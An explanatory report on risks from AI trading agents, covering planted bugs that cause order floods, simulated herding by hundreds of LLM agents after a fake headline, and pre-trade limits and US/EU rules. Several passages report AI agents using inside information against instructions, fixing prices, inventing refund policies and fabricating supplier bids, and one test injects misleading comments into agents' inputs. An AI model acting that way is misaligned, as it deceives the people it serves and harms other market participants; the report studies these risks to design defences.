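They tested the fault on two designs, each starting with $5,000. In the "procedural" design, the agent went through fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. The fault kept showing it the same positive holding, so it sold that holding again each time it rebalanced its portfolio. The simulator allowed short sales, and the agent built up a short position in a rising market. Its cash balance rose with every sale, but the account's value fell to $1,928.82. On average, its positions were worth about 6.5 times as much as the account, compared with about a fifth as much in the run without the fault.

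In the "adaptive" design, the model chose its own tools and actions. When a fault made its holding always appear as zero, it kept buying a stock it already owned. Because the market rose, it ended the month with a return of 9.8%, compared with 7.8% without the fault, so an evaluation based on profit would have favored the faulty version.

The adaptive agent's positions averaged 88% of the account's value, compared with 647% for the procedural agent. This is probably because buying uses up cash, so an account that cannot borrow eventually has to stop. Short selling brings cash in, and nothing in the procedural agent's code made it stop when that happened, which is also why the running case is dangerous.

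Yan and colleagues also corrupted the position record by adding false trades to it at intervals. This lowered the adaptive agent's return to 1.9% and turned the procedural agent's small gain into a small loss, but neither agent built up an extreme position. The false trades hurt the procedural agent much less than the frozen record had, but hurt the adaptive agent more. Only the frozen record made the agents repeatedly make the same trade, so it is the more urgent fault for a tester looking for floods to plant.

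The results cover only one month and give a single figure for each condition, so chance may explain some of the differences. The size of the procedural agent's loss depended on a rising market, and in a falling one the same fault might have made money. Yan and colleagues reported returns and exposure for this fault, but not the number of orders. Their agents traded at the pace of their own decisions, not five times a second. The test replayed prices, so it could not measure harm to other traders.

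In another test, Yan and colleagues fed an agent false prices that showed Microsoft and Apple down by about 60%. The agent bought nine Apple shares and five Microsoft shares, then sold them all the next day after a false rebound. A day later it wrongly reported that it still held the Apple shares, which led it to do nothing. Yan and colleagues concluded that the model had lost track of its holdings. However, according to their log, that day's input showed that some shares remained, so the model may have relied on a faulty record. Without the exact input, a tester could blame the wrong part of the system.

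### How two models traded when nothing was broken

Nandi and colleagues studied agents with legitimate tasks and working code. They ran Claude Haiku 5.5 in 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240. In some sessions the model had to buy 40 lots, the simulator's unit of quantity, as cheaply as it could. In the others it acted as a market maker and could hold at most 30 lots, long or short.

Nandi and colleagues also varied the conditions around the model. Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. Some sessions had checks that could reject an order, and some had prices that reacted to the order book. In some simulated markets, other traders' orders became scarce, a trend reversed or the price jumped. They fixed their plan before running the sessions they reported, which made it harder to choose a favourable comparison afterwards.

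The buying task triggered no conduct alerts. Sonnet completed nearly all of its order, and Haiku only about 60%. As market makers, the models triggered alerts in 15 sessions, all for placing an order that mistakenly traded against one of their own waiting orders. Sonnet did this in 10 of the 30 sessions where it had neither checks on its orders nor a conduct reminder.

Such a trade is a small error, but it is relevant to the running case because it shows that a model can fail to use accurate information about its own account. Sonnet traded with itself in a third of those sessions even though it received a correct list of its open orders every 60 seconds.

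The absence of worse alerts is weak evidence against floods. Nandi and colleagues did not simulate a lost confirmation, and they limited the agent's position size in every session, even when they switched the other checks off. The model placed its own orders at each decision, so no separate code could loop between decisions. Their alerts covered only particular trading patterns, and steady selling like that in the running case would not have triggered any of them. Testing that case in TradeGauntlet would require loosening the position limit and adding order code that keeps selling until it receives a fill.

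### Whether the instruction to maximise profit matters

The owner in the running case tells the agent to maximise profit, and research on AI agents gives some reason to worry about that instruction. Schneier (2023), in *AI Decides to Engage in Insider Trading*, described an early simulation that put a stock-trading agent under pressure. Its manager demanded better results, its search for low- and medium-risk trades failed, and a colleague forecast a market downturn. Another employee then gave it inside information about a profitable trade and made clear that management would not approve of using it, but the agent made the trade anyway.

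Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes newer and broader experiments. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard, working with the AI safety company Andon Labs, had 20 models each run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Each began with $500 and had to find suppliers, set prices and answer complaints. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. Some agents invented company policies to avoid giving refunds, and some agreed with competitors to fix prices. Soltes called the misconduct deliberate, based partly on the agents' written reasoning.

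A newer model, Claude Opus 5, behaved similarly in a later run. It fabricated bids from suppliers while reaching a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

These experiments show that agents may break rules while pursuing profit. They are much weaker evidence that the profit instruction caused the misconduct, because the accounts of them describe no matching group of agents with a neutral goal. An agent told only to run the vending machine might also have refused some of the same refunds.

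A pricing experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) compared agents told to maximise profit with agents told to maximise profit and avoid collusion. The added instruction lowered the average price from $1.554 to $1.474 and the average "profit gain" from 0.202 to zero. On the usual scale for this measure, zero is the profit expected under ordinary competition and one is the profit of a monopoly. Gains varied widely among the agents told only to maximise profit, but the comparison suggests that a stated limit can change what a profit-seeking agent does.

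Models do not always obey a stated limit. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that prohibitions written for a specific task reduced models' compliance with unethical instructions but usually did not eliminate it. In TradeGauntlet, the conduct reminder lowered Sonnet's alert rate by 11 percentage points without detectably reducing its trading. It made Haiku trade less but had no detectable effect on its alerts, which were already rare.

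A prompt's wording can also change how often an agent trades. When Yan and colleagues reversed key directions in the adaptive agent's prompt, its trades over the month rose from 47 to 391. The procedural agent, which followed fixed stages, traded about as often as before. Retesting after a prompt edit therefore matters most when the model chooses its own actions.

### Separating misconduct from a bug

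An agent that fixes prices to earn more has chosen a forbidden way to reach its goal. The order code in the running case sends its 3,000 orders because of a fault, and would send them even if the owner had asked only to sell 1,000 shares. A model's good conduct offers little protection against that kind of fault. Sonnet 5.5 refused in all 240 rounds when Nandi and colleagues asked it to devise manipulative orders that would escape detection, but it often traded with itself by mistake.

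An older vending-machine test shows that a mistaken belief can make an agent fail without any misconduct. In one run described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought its stock had arrived before it had, so its attempts to fill the machine failed. It searched for a support team that did not exist, declared the business closed and then complained about "unauthorized fees" when the daily charges continued. The model had noticed that something was wrong but misunderstood the cause. A trading agent in that state might stop safely, or it might send a burst of orders to correct a position that was never wrong, so testers should log which of the two happens.

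A tester can separate the effect of the instruction from that of the bug by trying four versions of the running case, with and without the lost confirmation and with a neutral or profit-seeking instruction. If both instructions lead to 3,000 orders with the bug and ten without it, the wording made no difference. If the profit-seeking agent sends thousands of orders even when the code works, its strategy is the problem. The bug may also start the flood under both instructions, but the profit-seeking agent may take longer to stop it.

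That delay is plausible because an agent whose only goal was profit might take its account figures as a sign of success and keep going. After one minute in Wang and Saxena's market, the agent's faulty records would show $2.9 million in cash and 1,000 shares still to sell. Even the broker's correct records would show an account worth about $152,000, up from $100,000, because the agent's own selling would have lowered the price of the shares it owes. That gain would last only until the price recovered. None of the experiments above combined a planted bug with different instructions, so this remains a guess.

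In the Harvard experiment, agents paid a fee for the text they generated, and some began to reject refund requests without reviewing them. A trading agent that must cover its own running costs might similarly save money by checking its position less often. To test this, a tester can charge the agent for each check in half the runs and compare how long the flood lasts with and without the charge.

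## Testing many agents in one simulated market

An agent with no bugs can pass every test on its own and still help cause a crash if many similar agents sell the same stock at the same time. To find this kind of flood, a tester has to put many agents in one market, where each agent's sales change the price the others receive.

Wang and Saxena first measured how three language models respond to a falling price or an alarming headline, then simulated hundreds of agents that respond in the same way.

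### How three models responded to a headline

The models were gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). Each model responded three times to each of 108 market descriptions, for 324 calls per model. Each description covered one of three large US stocks, its recent prices and an account's holding of 300 shares. The price change over the previous five minutes ranged from −6% to +6%. The account either had just bought the shares or was 3% down on them. Half the descriptions also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade.

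| Model | Sold after the headline | Response to price changes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 77% of cases | Never traded |
| DeepSeek | 100% | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall, if the holding was at a loss |
| Gemini | 100% | Bought after falls in up to 67% of cases if the holding was new, and sold in up to 33% if it was at a loss |

When the models sold in response to the headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. For one owner, that is a cautious response to bad news, and it becomes dangerous only when hundreds of other agents receive the same news.

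Changing the headline made little difference. Wang and Saxena replaced the SEC report with a lowered profit forecast or a chief executive's resignation, and tried a longer prompt in which analysts summarised the market and a risk manager urged caution. DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for every combination of headline and prompt, and Luna in at least 20. With the longer prompt and no headline, the models sold in four or five of 27 cases.

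They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. All three models always sold everything after the fake press release that cost the US technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. The models responded differently to a false 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of decisions on each of these two hoaxes. Luna held in 318 of its 324 decisions on them, and most of its replies noted that the news needed confirmation.

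Gemini sold in 96% of decisions when the tweet referred to "the President", but in only 28% when it named Barack Obama, as the original did. When Gemini did not sell on the original version, it usually identified the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax, so its training data probably covered the event. Testers should therefore write new headlines, because a famous hoax may test a model's memory instead of its judgement.

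### From one model's answers to hundreds of agents

If a simulation asked a model to make every decision, 400 agents each deciding 15 times in a simulated hour would need 6,000 calls for one run and 300,000 for 50 runs. Wang and Saxena instead turned the measured answers into probabilities. If DeepSeek sold in eight of its nine answers to a situation, an agent based on DeepSeek sells in that situation 89% of the time. They estimated the probabilities for situations between the ones they had tested.

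To give the agents a realistic delay, Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several model-driven roles, including analysts and a risk team, debate each trade. The median decision over five complete runs took more than 240 seconds. They used the smallest model that the software supports and the shortest reasoning, so most other configurations would probably be slower. They therefore had each simulated agent decide once every 240 seconds, and staggered the agents so that they did not all act in the same second.

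Between 0 and 800 of these agents, each with 300 shares, traded for an hour in the market described in the previous section. Ten minutes in, an attacker published the fake SEC report. It reached each agent with a probability of 14 in 15, because 14 of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed take news as an input. With no agents in the market, the fake report lowered the price by only 0.1%.

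The headline caused a flash crash, a price fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. Results for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these. In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 for about four minutes after the headline while the agents were still deciding. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as value traders bought.

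Much of the loss fell on the agents' owners. With 400 agents, they lost an average of 5.2% compared with holding their shares, or about $1,560 on a $30,000 position. An attacker who had sold the stock short before publishing the headline could have profited from the fall without breaking into any accounts.

### How a few hundred sales become a crash

The 200 agents that crashed the market in 92% of runs held only 60,000 shares in total. In the same market, a conventional program sold twice as many shares over ten minutes and lowered the price by 2.6%. The agents lowered the price more because each sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one 240-second cycle.

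The table below shows the calculation for DeepSeek, assuming that 14 in 15 agents each sell 300 shares, spread evenly over 240 seconds. The predicted fall is the selling rate divided by 80, as in the running case.

| Agents | Shares held | Average selling, shares a second | Predicted fall | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 117 | $1.46 | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | 175 | $2.19 | 30% |
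| 200 | 60,000 | 233 | $2.92 | 92% |
| 300 | 90,000 | 350 | $4.38 | 100% |
| 400 | 120,000 | 467 | $5.83 | 100% |

With 200 agents, the average selling rate predicts a fall of less than 3%, but the fall reached 5% in almost every run. This is probably because the orders arrived unevenly. About 187 agents sold in 240 seconds, an average of roughly three every four seconds, but sometimes several sold at once.

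Suppose the price is already $2.92 below value and price impact has risen to its maximum of $0.002 a share. If four agents sell in the same second, they sell 1,200 shares in total, while the value traders buy about 234. The other 966 shares lower the price by another $1.93, to $4.85 below value. Two more orders in the next second would push the price more than $5 below value.

This also explains why price impact matters here, although it did not affect how far the price finally fell in the running case. Steady selling gives the value traders time to catch up, but a group of large orders can push the price down before those traders respond. When Wang and Saxena held price impact at its calm level, 200 agents caused no crashes. With each agent's sale split into four orders over the cycle, 200 agents also caused no crashes, but 400 still caused a crash in every run.

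The 300 agents described in the first section would do more damage, because each sells 1,000 shares. If all their orders arrived within 240 seconds, they would sell an average of 1,250 shares a second. The predicted fall is $15.63, compared with $6.25 in the running case, because the agents sell 300,000 shares in four minutes and the bug takes ten minutes to sell the same number.

These agent counts apply only when every agent holds the same stock and the market resembles the simulated one, which Wang and Saxena compare to the market for a thinly traded stock. Three hundred agents holding 300 different stocks would not cause this crash.

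### Agents that deepen a fall they did not start

Some agents can make a crash worse even without any news. Wang and Saxena removed the headline and had a conventional program start a fall in the price by selling a large number of shares. The table gives the average deepest fall when there were no halts or loss limits on the agents.

| Cause of the initial fall | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 DeepSeek agents | 400 Gemini agents |
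|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Program sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Program sells 220,000 shares in five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

DeepSeek's agents made both falls much worse because they tend to sell when the price has dropped and their holding is at a loss. The program's selling put some agents in that situation. Their sales lowered the price further, which increased the remaining agents' losses and made them more likely to sell too. With 800 DeepSeek agents, the 9.2% fall became 23.7%. Gemini's agents had a smaller effect because they bought some of the shares as the price fell.

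Luna's agents did not deepen either fall because they never traded on price changes alone. The three models would have seemed almost equally dangerous in a test that used only the headline, so testers also need to include a price shock with no news.

The results for price shocks are less certain than those for the headline. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the headline, but their responses to price varied, and Wang and Saxena had only nine answers for each situation. To test the effect of this, they repeatedly redrew the nine answers at random from the originals and reran the simulation. DeepSeek's 17.3% result changed little, with most values between 15.8% and 18.1%. But the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a flash crash ranged from 0% to 100%. More calls to Gemini would narrow that range at little cost.

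#### Checking the result with live model calls

Wang and Saxena tested whether agents that follow fixed probabilities behave differently from a model that receives prices as they fall. They had Luna make every agent's decisions for ten minutes after the headline, using 10,003 separate calls. The prices it received reflected the drop caused by its own agents' sales. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same number as with the measured probabilities. With 400 agents, it crashed in all five runs under both methods.

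This supports the shortcut for the headline test but provides little evidence about the price shocks, because Luna was the only model that did not respond to price. A similar check with DeepSeek would test whether agents keep selling as their sales increase one another's losses.

### Whether a mix of agents would be safer

Mixing models, which might make agents act less alike, made the market safer only in some cases. With 200 agents divided among the three models, the market still crashed after the headline in 92% of runs, because all three models sell on that kind of news. Mixing helped in the larger price shock, where 400 agents deepened the fall to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone. A third of the mixed agents used Luna and did not join the selling.

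Varying the agents' instructions prevented some crashes and caused others. Wang and Saxena gave each agent one of five investor personas, such as a buy-and-hold saver or a momentum trader, who follows price trends. Some of DeepSeek's personas held their shares after the headline, so 200 agents crashed the market in only 4% of runs, although 400 still crashed it every time. But Luna's momentum traders began selling when prices fell, so 400 Luna agents turned the smaller program's sale into a flash crash in every run. They had never done so when they all had the same prompt.

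Shared prompts can also make agents more alike. Wang and Saxena cite a stress test by Apte in which such prompts concentrated the actions of language-model traders. This is a form of correlated trading, but not necessarily a flood of orders.

#### Why more agents may not average out

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied how similar models are across providers. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and divided each model's trades into two parts. The "corrective" part responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The rest may come from a price trend, a news story or a habit of the model. If these leftover trades are independent, one agent's mistaken purchase tends to offset another's mistaken sale. If they are correlated, some of the error remains however many agents trade:

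variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's leftover trades, and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a minimum of 0.010 for a very large group. With 100 independent agents, the variance would be about 0.0002, so correlation makes the variance roughly 50 times larger.

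More capable models had more strongly correlated leftover trades, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. That would limit the benefit of mixing models from several companies. However, the comparison uses only seven models, which form 21 pairs. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the statistical tests may overstate the evidence for the link with capability.

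### When shared information helps or harms

Similar agents can also make market prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in an asset whose true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. They replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The more random traders they replaced, the more closely the price followed the true value. When only agents traded, the average gap between the price and the true value was between about $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model.

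They then gave every agent eight misleading comments in each round. These said that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. At a true value of $120, an agent that followed them would value the asset at about $92 to $96, and so might sell at $100 when it should have been buying. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times its level with random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

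This was a severe test, because the comments included an instruction as well as a false claim. It measured persistent mispricing, not a flood of orders. The price rule also divides net buying or selling by the number of traders, so 400 agents making the same trade move the price no more than 200 would. The simulation therefore cannot show how many agents it takes to cause a crash. In Wang and Saxena's market, by contrast, twice as many identical sales put twice as much pressure on the price.

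*Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* varies how many documents the agents share, while keeping their market data and risk controls the same and preventing them from communicating. Any change in how similarly they trade should then come from the shared documents. A tester could likewise vary how many agents receive the fake headline. When only half the agents received it in Wang and Saxena's market, a group of 200 DeepSeek agents caused no crashes, but a group of 400 caused one every time.

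### Simulations with similar agents and no flood

A market of identical models with identical instructions does not always crash. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that markets of language-model traders usually settled near the asset's true value, whereas similar experiments with people have often produced bubbles and crashes. According to a survey by Xu and colleagues, *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), each single-model market had 20 copies of one model, all with the same prompt and the goal of maximising profit. The agents also ended with more similar portfolios than human traders do, but this did no obvious harm in a market where nothing prompted them all to sell.

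*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulated a more detailed market with an order book, dividends and eight agents based on GPT-4o. Each agent normally began with 10,000 shares and $1 million. A share paid an expected dividend of $1.40 a round and cash earned 5%, so the share was worth $1.40 ÷ 0.05, or $28. When trading started at $14, the price rose towards $28. When it started at $56, the price was still far above $28 after 15 rounds.

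The choice of agents may explain some of that difference. Two of the eight were told to be optimistic about the price, none were told to be pessimistic, and the rules prohibited short selling. Lopez-Lira also found that agents followed their assigned strategies even when they lost money. He warned that many agents built on similar models could respond together and destabilise a market, but these runs produced mispricing but no order flood. The software rejected any sale of shares an agent did not own, so it would have stopped the running case after 1,000 shares. His later presentation lists an example with aggressive short selling, which would be a better starting point for that test.

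The way a simulation schedules trades can also rule out a flood. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 traders and replaced some of them with agents that used Llama 3.1 8B to choose between buying and selling, while conventional rules set the price and quantity. The simulation reproduced a pattern from real markets, in which a stock close to its all-time high tends to have lower returns afterwards. But only one randomly chosen trader could place an order at each step, so hundreds of agents could never react to a headline at once, however similar their decisions were.

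#### Evidence that AI agents herd less than people

Hansen and Lee (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. In these experiments, each participant typically has some private information about an asset and can also see what others have done. The models made more rational decisions than people and relied mainly on their private information instead of market trends. Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of AI investment advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

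This does not contradict the headline result, because the agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation did not need to copy one another. Nearly all of them received the same report and responded to it in the same way. Agents' tendency to ignore the crowd offers no protection when they all have the same information. The DeepSeek results for price shocks are harder to reconcile with Hansen and Lee's, since the DeepSeek agents did sell in response to a falling price. However, they were already losing money on a holding, which may have mattered more than the price trend.

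### Agents that plan around other traders

Agents can also cause trouble by acting strategically. Lopez-Lira describes a 2024 paper by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI speculators learned through trial and error to keep their profits above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. In one version, price movements triggered changes in the agents' behaviour, which can discourage each agent from competing too hard.

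Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes more recent research involving Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback investors", who buy after a price rises and sell after it falls. DeepSeek's agents behaved partly like this when they were losing money. A speculator that had learned their habits could sell enough shares to start a price fall, wait for the agents to sell, and buy the shares back at a lower price.

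The speculators would trade strategically and might place few orders themselves. A flood would occur only if the investors they manipulated sold in large numbers. A tester could check for this by adding one agent that profits from falling prices to a market of ordinary agents, then comparing how far prices fall with and without it. That agent would need to learn over many runs, because a single simulated hour might be too short for it to discover how the other agents trade.

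### The central banks' simulation work

Central banks have begun to study the same problem. In 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum that AI agents could amplify market volatility if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers. The Bank of England was working on simulation methods with Germany's Bundesbank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Breeden said the aim was to learn "which aspects of agent design could drive herding behaviour", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

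Computer Weekly reported no results from the project. The simulations would need to vary the agents' design and number separately to be useful to regulators, because the same prompt may be harmless with 100 agents and cause a crash with 300, and a safer prompt may only raise the number at which the crash begins.

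## Setting limits that block orders before they reach the market

A pre-trade limit is a check outside the model that can reject an order before it reaches the market. In the running case, one such limit would stop the flood after two seconds by refusing any sale that would take the total past 1,000 shares in the broker's records. Other common limits would let all 3,000 orders through, because each order is small and ordinary.

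### Limits on a single order

An order-size limit compares the quantity on each order with a maximum, such as 1,000 shares. Every order in the running case is for 100 shares, so the limit blocks none of them. Nandi and colleagues describe the same weakness in TradeGauntlet, where a size limit can reject one order for 60 lots but accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. The limit would catch the wrong-unit fault from the single-agent tests, in which the agent tries to sell 10,000 shares at once.

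An order-value limit caps quantity times price, so one maximum can cover both a $5 stock and a $5,000 stock. A $200,000 maximum would also pass every order in the running case, since none is worth more than $10,000. A market order doesn't specify a price, so the check has to use a recent quote or trade. If that price is out of date, the check can pass an order it should have rejected.

A price collar rejects orders priced too far from a reference price. Suppose it rejects any sale below $95. In the running case's simulated market, the price reaches $95 after about 50 seconds and 250 orders, when the agent has already sold 25,000 shares.

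Even then, the collar would not end the flood unless it also switched the agent off. When the collar rejects the agent's orders, the value traders' buying pushes the price back above $95 and the next orders go through. Value traders buy 400 shares a second at that price, so the agent can keep selling at about that rate. By the end of the ten minutes it would have sold about 245,000 shares, compared with 300,000 without the collar.

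A collar with a moving reference price can be weaker still. For example, it might reject sell orders priced more than 5% below the average of the previous five minutes. In the running case, the average falls along with the price and the gap between them peaks at about 4.8%, so the collar never blocks an order. If price impact were five times its calm level from the start, the price would fall faster and the collar would start blocking orders after about ten seconds.

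### Limits on a series of orders

A message limit caps how many instructions a program can send in a given period. With a limit of 20 a minute, the faulty code uses up its allowance in four seconds and has to wait for the next minute to send more. Over ten minutes it sells 20,000 shares instead of 300,000, which is still 19,000 more than the account owned.

The limit should count changes to existing orders as well as new ones, but always let cancellations through, because the owner may need to withdraw many waiting orders at once. Nandi and colleagues follow this principle in TradeGauntlet, which can block new orders from an account that has cancelled more than 90% of its recent orders. Their rule would not stop the running case because it involves no cancellations.

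A repeated-execution throttle counts how many times a trading strategy has run and switches it off at a fixed number until a person switches it back on. Whoever sets the throttle has to decide what counts as one run. If each order counts and the maximum is 20, the example strategy stops after four seconds, having sent orders for 2,000 shares. If the whole decision to sell 1,000 shares counts as one run, the count stays at one while the code sends 3,000 orders.

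A position limit caps how many shares an account can own or owe. A limit that forbids short sales would stop the running case after ten orders, and so would a cap of 1,000 on total shares sold. But an agent that buys and then sells 100 shares every second might never hold more than 100, so a position limit would not stop it, while a cap on total sales would.

The count should include orders that the agent has sent but the market has not yet filled. If fills took one second to reach the broker's records, a limit that counted only fills would let through another five orders, totaling 500 shares.

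A credit limit compares the cost of an order with the money available to the account. As the first section showed, an account with $1 million of buying power would run out after about 21 seconds if the price stayed at $100. The limit offers less protection as accounts get larger, and it doesn't restrict sales of shares the account already owns.

A daily loss limit blocks new orders once the account has lost a set amount. It is a poor defence against this flood because of the temporary gain described earlier. At the end of the ten minutes, the account has about $28.2 million in cash and owes 299,000 shares priced at $93.75, so it appears to be worth about $191,000, up from $100,000. A $5,000 loss limit would take effect only when the price began to recover, after all 3,000 orders had gone out.

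The table applies each limit separately to the running case. The settings are invented, and the simulated price follows the same calm-market rule as before.

| Limit | First rejection | Shares sold in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Order size: at most 1,000 shares | Never | 300,000 |
| Order value: at most $200,000 | Never | 300,000 |
| Price collar: no sales below $95 | About 50 seconds | About 245,000 |
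| Message rate: 20 orders a minute | 4 seconds | 20,000 |
| Repeated execution: off after 20 orders | 4 seconds | 2,000 |
| Total sales: 1,000 shares, from the broker's records | 2 seconds | 1,000 |
| Credit: $1 million, at a steady $100 a share | About 21 seconds | About 10,700 |
| Daily loss: $5,000 | Never | 300,000 |

#### Limits when many agents sell at once

If 300 agents each sell 1,000 shares that they own, every order would pass all the limits in the table, at least until the price fell below $95. A smaller order-size limit does nothing in the running case, but it could help here by forcing each agent to split its sale. In the simulations described earlier, this prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

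Wang and Saxena tested two limits together on their simulated agents. One capped each agent's position at its starting level of 300 shares, and the other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the limits reduced the average fall after the fake headline from 9.6% to 3.6%. The market still crashed in 6% of runs with 400 agents, because the agents sold on the news before they had lost anything. The limits worked better when a conventional program started the fall. With the limits, the market fell 9.2% in the larger price shock, the same as with no agents, compared with 17.3% when the agents had no limits.

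A broker could also cap the total sales of one stock across all its customers' agents. But if other customers' agents had already reached the cap, it might block someone who had a good reason to sell. It also would not cover agents at other brokers.

### A limit that uses the agent's own records

A limit enforced outside the model can still fail if it relies on the agent's own records. Suppose the order code in the running case blocks short sales by checking the position in those records before each order. The bug keeps the recorded position at 1,000 shares, so each order to sell 100 appears to leave 900, and the rule approves all 3,000 orders.

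The same check works if it uses the broker's records, which show zero shares after the tenth order, because the limit and the order code then no longer depend on the same faulty number. Wang and Saxena applied this principle to their loss limit, which used the broker's prices and none of the text the model had received.

A simple counter inside the agent's program would also stop the running case if it added up the orders sent and ignored fills. However, it would reset to zero if the program restarted, as it does in the single-agent tests' restart fault, and the agent could then sell its full allowance again. A count kept by the broker would survive the restart.

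Testers can check for this weakness by running the same planted bug twice, first with the limit using the agent's records and then with it using the broker's. They should also confirm that the limit can reject an order, since Knight Capital's position limit could not.

### Citigroup's 2022 basket error

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London made an error while entering a sale, and the firm's several layers of limits stopped only part of it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which regulate the firm in the UK, published their findings in May 2024.

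A Citigroup trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked about $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm designed to sell the basket in portions over the day. Before the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges, which was less than 1% of what had passed the controls but about 24 times the intended sale.

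The FCA found that Citigroup had no hard block (a rejection the trader could not override) that would have stopped the whole basket. The trader received a pop-up alert with a long list of warnings, but could dismiss it without scrolling down to read them all. The two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total.

The blocks that worked stopped only parts of the basket, so the rest could continue. A limit on the basket's total value would have caught the error at once, since the basket was thousands of times larger than intended. Order-size limits further along the route were less likely to catch it after the algorithm split the basket, because each order was small, as in the running case.

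An AI agent might dismiss a warning even more easily than a hurried trader, because if the software lets the agent confirm its own order, the warning may only add a step. In their study of options-trading systems, Wang and Saxena describe a connection from the broker tastytrade that requires a trial run before each order. The trial run returns a short code, called a token, that permits the real order, but the agent that requests the token can also use it. Wang and Saxena recommend sending the confirmation through a channel the agent does not control.

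### What US and EU rules require

The main US rule on pre-trade limits is Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3-5*, 2011), the market access rule that the SEC enforced against Knight. The EU requirements are in Article 15 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. The UK kept its own copy of RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

| Limit | US Rule 15c3-5 | Article 15 of RTS 6 |
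|---|---|---|
| Order size | Reject orders outside appropriate size limits | Maximum order volume |
| Order value | Not named separately | Maximum order value |
| Price | Reject orders outside appropriate price limits | Price collars |
| Message rate | Not named separately | Maximum number of new orders, changes and cancellations |
| Repetition | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Switch a strategy off after a set number of runs |
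| Credit and exposure | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit risk limits, applied where appropriate to clients, stocks, traders or the whole firm |
| Daily loss | Not named | Not named |

Neither text gives a number for any of these limits. Rule 15c3-5 requires "appropriate" thresholds, and a broker could set one that suits a large trading firm but lets the running case continue for minutes. The rule allows a broker to check price and size "over a short period of time" as well as order by order. A broker that added up an account's sales this way could catch the running case.

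RTS 6 goes further on several points that matter for a flood. A firm must include every order in its limit calculations as soon as it sends it, so orders count against the limits before they are filled. It must adjust its market and credit limits as prices and liquidity change. If the repeated-execution throttle switches a strategy off, the strategy stays off until a designated staff member switches it back on. A firm can send an order that its limits have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it, so an agent could not properly approve its own exception.

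#### Whether the rules cover a retail customer's agent

SEC Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders), including those that give customers that access. It places no duty on an individual who connects an AI agent to a brokerage account.

The rule's limits can still apply to the customer's agent, because its orders pass through a broker. The broker must keep its financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's agent should not be able to change them. The rule lets a broker hand some other checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but not the limits on credit, price, size and duplicate orders. The broker must review how well its controls work at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

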